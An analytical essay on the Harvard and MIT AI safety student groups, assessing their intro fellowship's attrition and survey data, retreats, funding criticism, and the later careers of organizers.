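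HAIST and MAIA had neglected several of these that fall. CBAI's first big project was the January bootcamp, which it based on Redwood Research's MLAB and ran with the two clubs. CBAI thus took on much of the engineering training that the intro fellowship had displaced. It also gave funders a local organization to pay, and later office grants for both groups went to CBAI instead of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

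CBAI advertised for full-time staff from the start, in roles from operations associate to co-director. Student organizers had been doing most of this work alongside their degrees, and Davies was due to graduate in 2023.

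## How well did the model work?

The intro fellowship has more published numbers than HAIST and MAIA's other programs. More than 230 people applied, and about 130 of them (at most 57%) enrolled in its 13 groups. About 60 were still attending when the organizers published *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* in December 2022, so about 54% of those who enrolled had stopped attending. The average group shrank from ten people to four or five.

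Marks and Davies gave a lower attrition figure in January 2023, around 40%, which would mean about 78 of the 130 stayed. They did not explain the difference. They were writing mainly about HAIST's groups, so the 40% may cover only Harvard. If each school had enrolled 65 people and Harvard had lost 40% of its participants, MIT would have had to lose about two-thirds to leave 60 in total. But nobody has published the split between the schools, and the organizers may have counted differently the second time.

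Losing half the participants is not necessarily a bad result for a free course with no grades. Georgia Tech's AI safety group had over 160 applications for a similar course in 2024–25. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members. They still recommended the course to every student group, because more than 90% of their organizers and engaged members had come through it. HAIST may have kept a similar share. It grew from about 15 members in June 2022 to 35 in March 2023. If the 20 additional members all came from the fall course, they were about 15% of those who enrolled. The share could be higher if some original members had left by then.

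The two AI governance reading groups kept a much larger share of their participants, with 14 of 15 continuing. Fifteen people is too few to say much about the format, and they may have been unusually committed to begin with.

### The survey

Participants who answered the final survey rated the course 8.6 out of 10. HAIST also asked people before and after the course how much they were considering a career in AI safety, and the average rose from 4.7 to 7.4, apparently on the same scale. This is the most direct evidence that the course changed anyone's plans, but Marks and Davies warned that part of the rise was probably due to different people answering the two surveys.

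Suppose ten people start a course, and six rate their interest in a safety career at 7 while the other four rate it at 1. Their average is 4.6. If the four uninterested people drop out, the average rises to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind.

HAIST's numbers put some limits on this explanation. Suppose 4.7 was the true average for everyone who enrolled, 40% of them left, and those who stayed had been at 7.4 all along. Those who left would then have started at an average of about 0.7, or almost no interest, which is hard to believe of students who had applied to a selective course on AI safety.

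But many of the people who stayed did not answer. Response rates were around 45% for the first survey and 65% for the second. The 65% is probably a share of those who finished, since only about 60% of the people who enrolled did so. In that case, the final average covers about 39% of the original participants. If their average had been 7.4 from the start, everyone else's would have to have been about 3, which is quite possible. So selection could explain the whole rise, but only if it was strong. It seems more likely that the course persuaded some people and that the survey results overstate the effect. The rating of 8.6 has the same weakness, because people who disliked the course had mostly stopped coming.

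HAIST could have avoided much of this problem by comparing each person's first and last answers. If it did, it has not published the result.

A later survey at the University of British Columbia found a much smaller change. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a course that Lucy and Josh ran there in fall 2024 in nearly the same format, with two-hour meetings, dinner, about an hour of silent reading and no homework. They asked participants how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 out of 5 among 22 people at the first session to 3.69 among 16 people at the last, and the median did not change. Josh had hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change many students' career plans, and he took the result as evidence against that.

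The rise at UBC was about 7% of the scale, compared with 27% at HAIST. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because it is easier to consider a career than to intend to pursue one. Harvard students also had researchers nearby who could show them what the job was like, while UBC had no faculty interested in AI safety and no significant safety organizations in the city. Still, the UBC result is a reason not to assume that eight or ten weeks of reading will change what students do after they graduate.

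### Why did MIT lose more people?

MAIA offered similar programs at MIT in the same term, which makes it the closest thing to a comparison group. It lost more people than HAIST did, and the organizers suggested that this was because it started late, had no office, and had fewer participants who took part with friends. They also wondered whether MIT students particularly disliked reading groups.

Any of these explanations could be right, but Harvard and MIT differed in all of these ways at once, and a comparison of only two campuses can't show which difference mattered. HAIST had also spent a spring building a community at Harvard before the course began. The organizers planned to address every suspected problem the following semester. That was sensible for running a club, but even a large improvement would not have shown which problem had been the serious one.

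Later events make it seem less likely that students were averse to reading groups. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) now holds its introductory course in its own office, in sections of about ten with two facilitators and dinner, and its *Get Involved* describes the course as the main way people join in. MAIA would probably have dropped the format if its students had strongly disliked it, but it has not published recent attrition figures.

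### Labor and mistakes

More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week for the two groups, for a total of at least 120 hours a week, or roughly 1,500 over three months. That is about 25 hours for each of the 60 people still attending the course, more than the 20 hours each attendee spent in meetings. The figure is too high for the course alone because it includes work on everything else the groups did, but it also leaves out much of the time of the organizers who worked nearly full-time.

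The 1,500 hours amount to less than a year of one person's full-time work. That time was well spent if the programs led even a few students to become safety researchers, but it is harder to justify if those students would have done so anyway. The organizers knew that most groups could not match this effort and advised them to make one or two core programs great before adding more.

They were fairly open about what had gone wrong, including focusing on beginners and starting research late. They also thought they had not tried hard enough to get existing members to do research during the term, and that the lack of advanced meetings at MIT had kept members there from forming a community like HAIST's.

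The slow start to the technical material is the hardest mistake to fix. Besides interpretability, participants especially liked two topics about how training goes wrong. One was specification gaming, in which a program satisfies its literal objective in a way its designers did not want. The other was goal misgeneralization, in which a program learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in new situations.

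Teaching such topics sooner might keep more people, but it would also weaken the early weeks as a filter. Given the group's aims, losing a talented student who gets bored with introductory essays matters more than losing one who only wanted to learn about neural networks. It is impossible to say how much of the 54% attrition was a failure without knowing why people left. A short survey of the people who stopped coming would have helped, but the organizers have not published one.

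MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) still teaches most of the reasons for concern first. In its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) curriculum, interpretability is in the seventh of nine units, after units on flawed training objectives, deception and the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But the curriculum begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning, so participants get some technical material early.

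### Retreats

HAIST and MAIA held two retreats near the end of the semester, and 85 people attended at least one. Attendees included the most enthusiastic participants in the introductory course, facilitators, research mentors and guests from organizations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The organizers called the retreats "unusually impactful", even compared with other retreats. Multiple participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field, and some later helped organize the groups.

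"Multiple" could mean three people or thirty. In 2022, Levin had guessed that 5–10% of people at an EA retreat make a major change in their priorities, which would be four to eight of the 85. Some of the 85 already worked in the field, so fewer than 85 could have switched into it. The organizers also reported only what people said around the time of the retreats and didn't report what they did a year later.

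That distinction matters because in 2023 a former president of Columbia University's EA group argued, in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, that retreats make people accept ideas too easily. A newcomer spends several days in an unfamiliar place, surrounded by confident people who know more about the subject, with no time to look up counterarguments. The writer had gone home from one such retreat convinced that AI safety was the top priority, and took several months to reconsider.

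HAIST's retreats were probably less vulnerable to this. Most of the students had spent weeks reading about AI safety and discussing it on their own campus, so they'd had a chance to form objections. The Columbia writer had also taken an introductory course first, but it was a general EA course that covered little about AI. Even so, enthusiasm at the end of a retreat is weak evidence of lasting change, and the organizers did not publish a follow-up.

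The Columbia criticism and Levin's view of what had made HAIST succeed both contributed to Levin's change of mind about retreats in August 2023. Levin had just helped run two retreats that the organizers considered a triumph, but now thought that retreats cost more than the original argument had assumed. Levin also thought they should be built around a specific audience and purpose, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to those who already work on it, instead of general bonding. Levin still thought groups should consider retreats.

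HAIST, since renamed the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and MAIA have continued to hold joint weekends every semester. At some of them, participants have built transformers from scratch and replicated research papers, which is close to what Levin came to recommend.

### Criticism of donor-funded groups

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported on wealthy donors' efforts to recruit students at elite universities to work on AI risk. Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent for the field, and that its university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses.

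Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". Gebru and other critics thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a course on human extinction, thought the movement's online forums had become a substitute for peer review and left out academic experts.

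An Open Philanthropy employee responded in an online discussion titled *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The employee said the half-billion figure covered eight years and included spending on EA and other existential risks, and that under 5% of it had gone to student activities. They added that only someone organizing full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000, and gave a typical group's budget as about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. On the main objection, they argued that present and future harms share a cause, the difficulty of making AI do what its designers intend, so work on one can help with the other.

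Tiku's main example was Stanford, and the article mentioned Harvard only in a list of campuses with AI safety groups, but some of the criticism still applies to HAIST. The reply about modest spending is reasonable for most groups but not for HAIST, whose first office grant alone was more than 30 times the typical budget of $7,500. It is not publicly known whether HAIST's own organizers received stipends, but Open Philanthropy did fund some of them for other organizing. Its *Kuhan Jeyapragasan University Group Organizing* records $250,000 for Jeyapragasan to support EA groups around the country and pay their organizers.

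Gebru's objection also applies to HAIST, because it chose to focus on catastrophic risks. UBC's experience suggests that students left to themselves might have chosen differently. Lucy and Josh's group there at first welcomed people worried about any harm from AI, including bias and deepfakes, and most of its members wanted to talk about present-day problems. This shows that a group's founders can have a large influence on which problems its members work on, though not that the students were right about which problems matter most.

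Edwards's complaint fits Harvard less well. Most of HAIST's facilitators in fall 2022 were PhD students, and professors including Lawrence Lessig and Martin Wattenberg have since spoken to members, according to AISST. But no professor chose the papers for the members' own weekly meetings.

Open Philanthropy later announced that it would stop offering new stipends to undergraduate organizers, while continuing to pay graduate organizers and AI safety groups' expenses (Rose, 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*). Its surveys had found that stipends substantively increased organizers' motivation and hours, but that other students often viewed the stipends somewhat negatively. Rose said that the decision was difficult and that the funder still thought student groups had a large effect on graduates' careers. The post did not include the data behind that view.

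### What lasted

Unlike many student clubs, the group outlasted its founders' time at Harvard. An undated AISST membership page reports around 95 members from Harvard College and several Harvard graduate schools, including law and business. In 2022 the group aimed to recruit undergraduates for technical careers, but by fall 2025 *Get Involved @ BKC*, a handout from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described a community of "technical, law, and policy students".

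MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has grown as well and reports more than 300 active members. It probably counts members more loosely than AISST does, since it also has a formal membership with an hour-long application.

AISST still uses much of the original teaching format. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which invited applications for spring 2026, offers eight weekly two-hour meetings with a meal in the group's Harvard Square office. The page reports over a hundred applicants each semester, about half of whom AISST accepted, but these figures may be old because its list of past courses ends in fall 2023. AISST members with research experience now lead the groups, including older undergraduates, most of whom could not lead them in fall 2022. The policy course has also grown. It had 15 people that first fall and has since had over 100 applicants, according to AISST's *Introductory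 AI Policy Fellowship*.

Reading during meetings also continued, at least in person. For summer 2025, AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* offered in-person groups that met for two hours a week with no outside reading. Online groups met for one hour and read for about an hour beforehand. AISST apparently decided that silent reading wasn't worth trying online, or had tried it and preferred homework. The format has lasted, which suggests that organizers find it practical and students tolerate it, but isn't evidence that students learn more from it.

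Several of the early organizers now have prominent jobs in AI safety:

- Davies leads a group at the UK AI Security Institute that attacks the safeguards on advanced AI models to find their weaknesses, according to MATS.
- Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on checking whether models are aligned, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*.
- Levin joined Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in June 2023 and works on grants for US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*.
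- Nadeau joined Coefficient Giving that October to work on technical AI safety.
- Jurkovic, who was AISST's deputy director in 2024, works at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Nikola Jurkovic* gives his work as running evaluations, studying threats and forecasting.

This list is impressive for a student club, but the people on it ran the programs and were not the newcomers the programs were meant to persuade. Marks had already taken part in MATS's summer 2022 research program before running the intro fellowship that fall. Organizing may have given them experience and contacts, as Lucy and Josh said it did for them at UBC. But people who spend their evenings organizing an AI safety club are likely to look for jobs in AI safety anyway. Two of the five now work for the club's main funder, so some of the people best placed to judge the model have an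 interest in its success.

The group's research has the same problem. AISST (2024) reported that members had released more than 24 papers and policy works since that June, many with substantial contributions from undergraduates. But it acknowledged that many members arrive "equipped to contribute". Marks, by then at Anthropic, contributed to five of the papers it described, and three others were about medical imaging.

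The 100 or so people who applied to HAIST in fall 2022 but did not enroll are a possible comparison group. The organizers presumably chose the stronger candidates, so comparing everyone would be unfair, but some of the people they turned down must have been nearly as good as the last ones they accepted. Four years later, most of these people's jobs would be easy to look up. A large difference between the two sets of borderline applicants would be better evidence of HAIST's effect on careers than anything the group has published.
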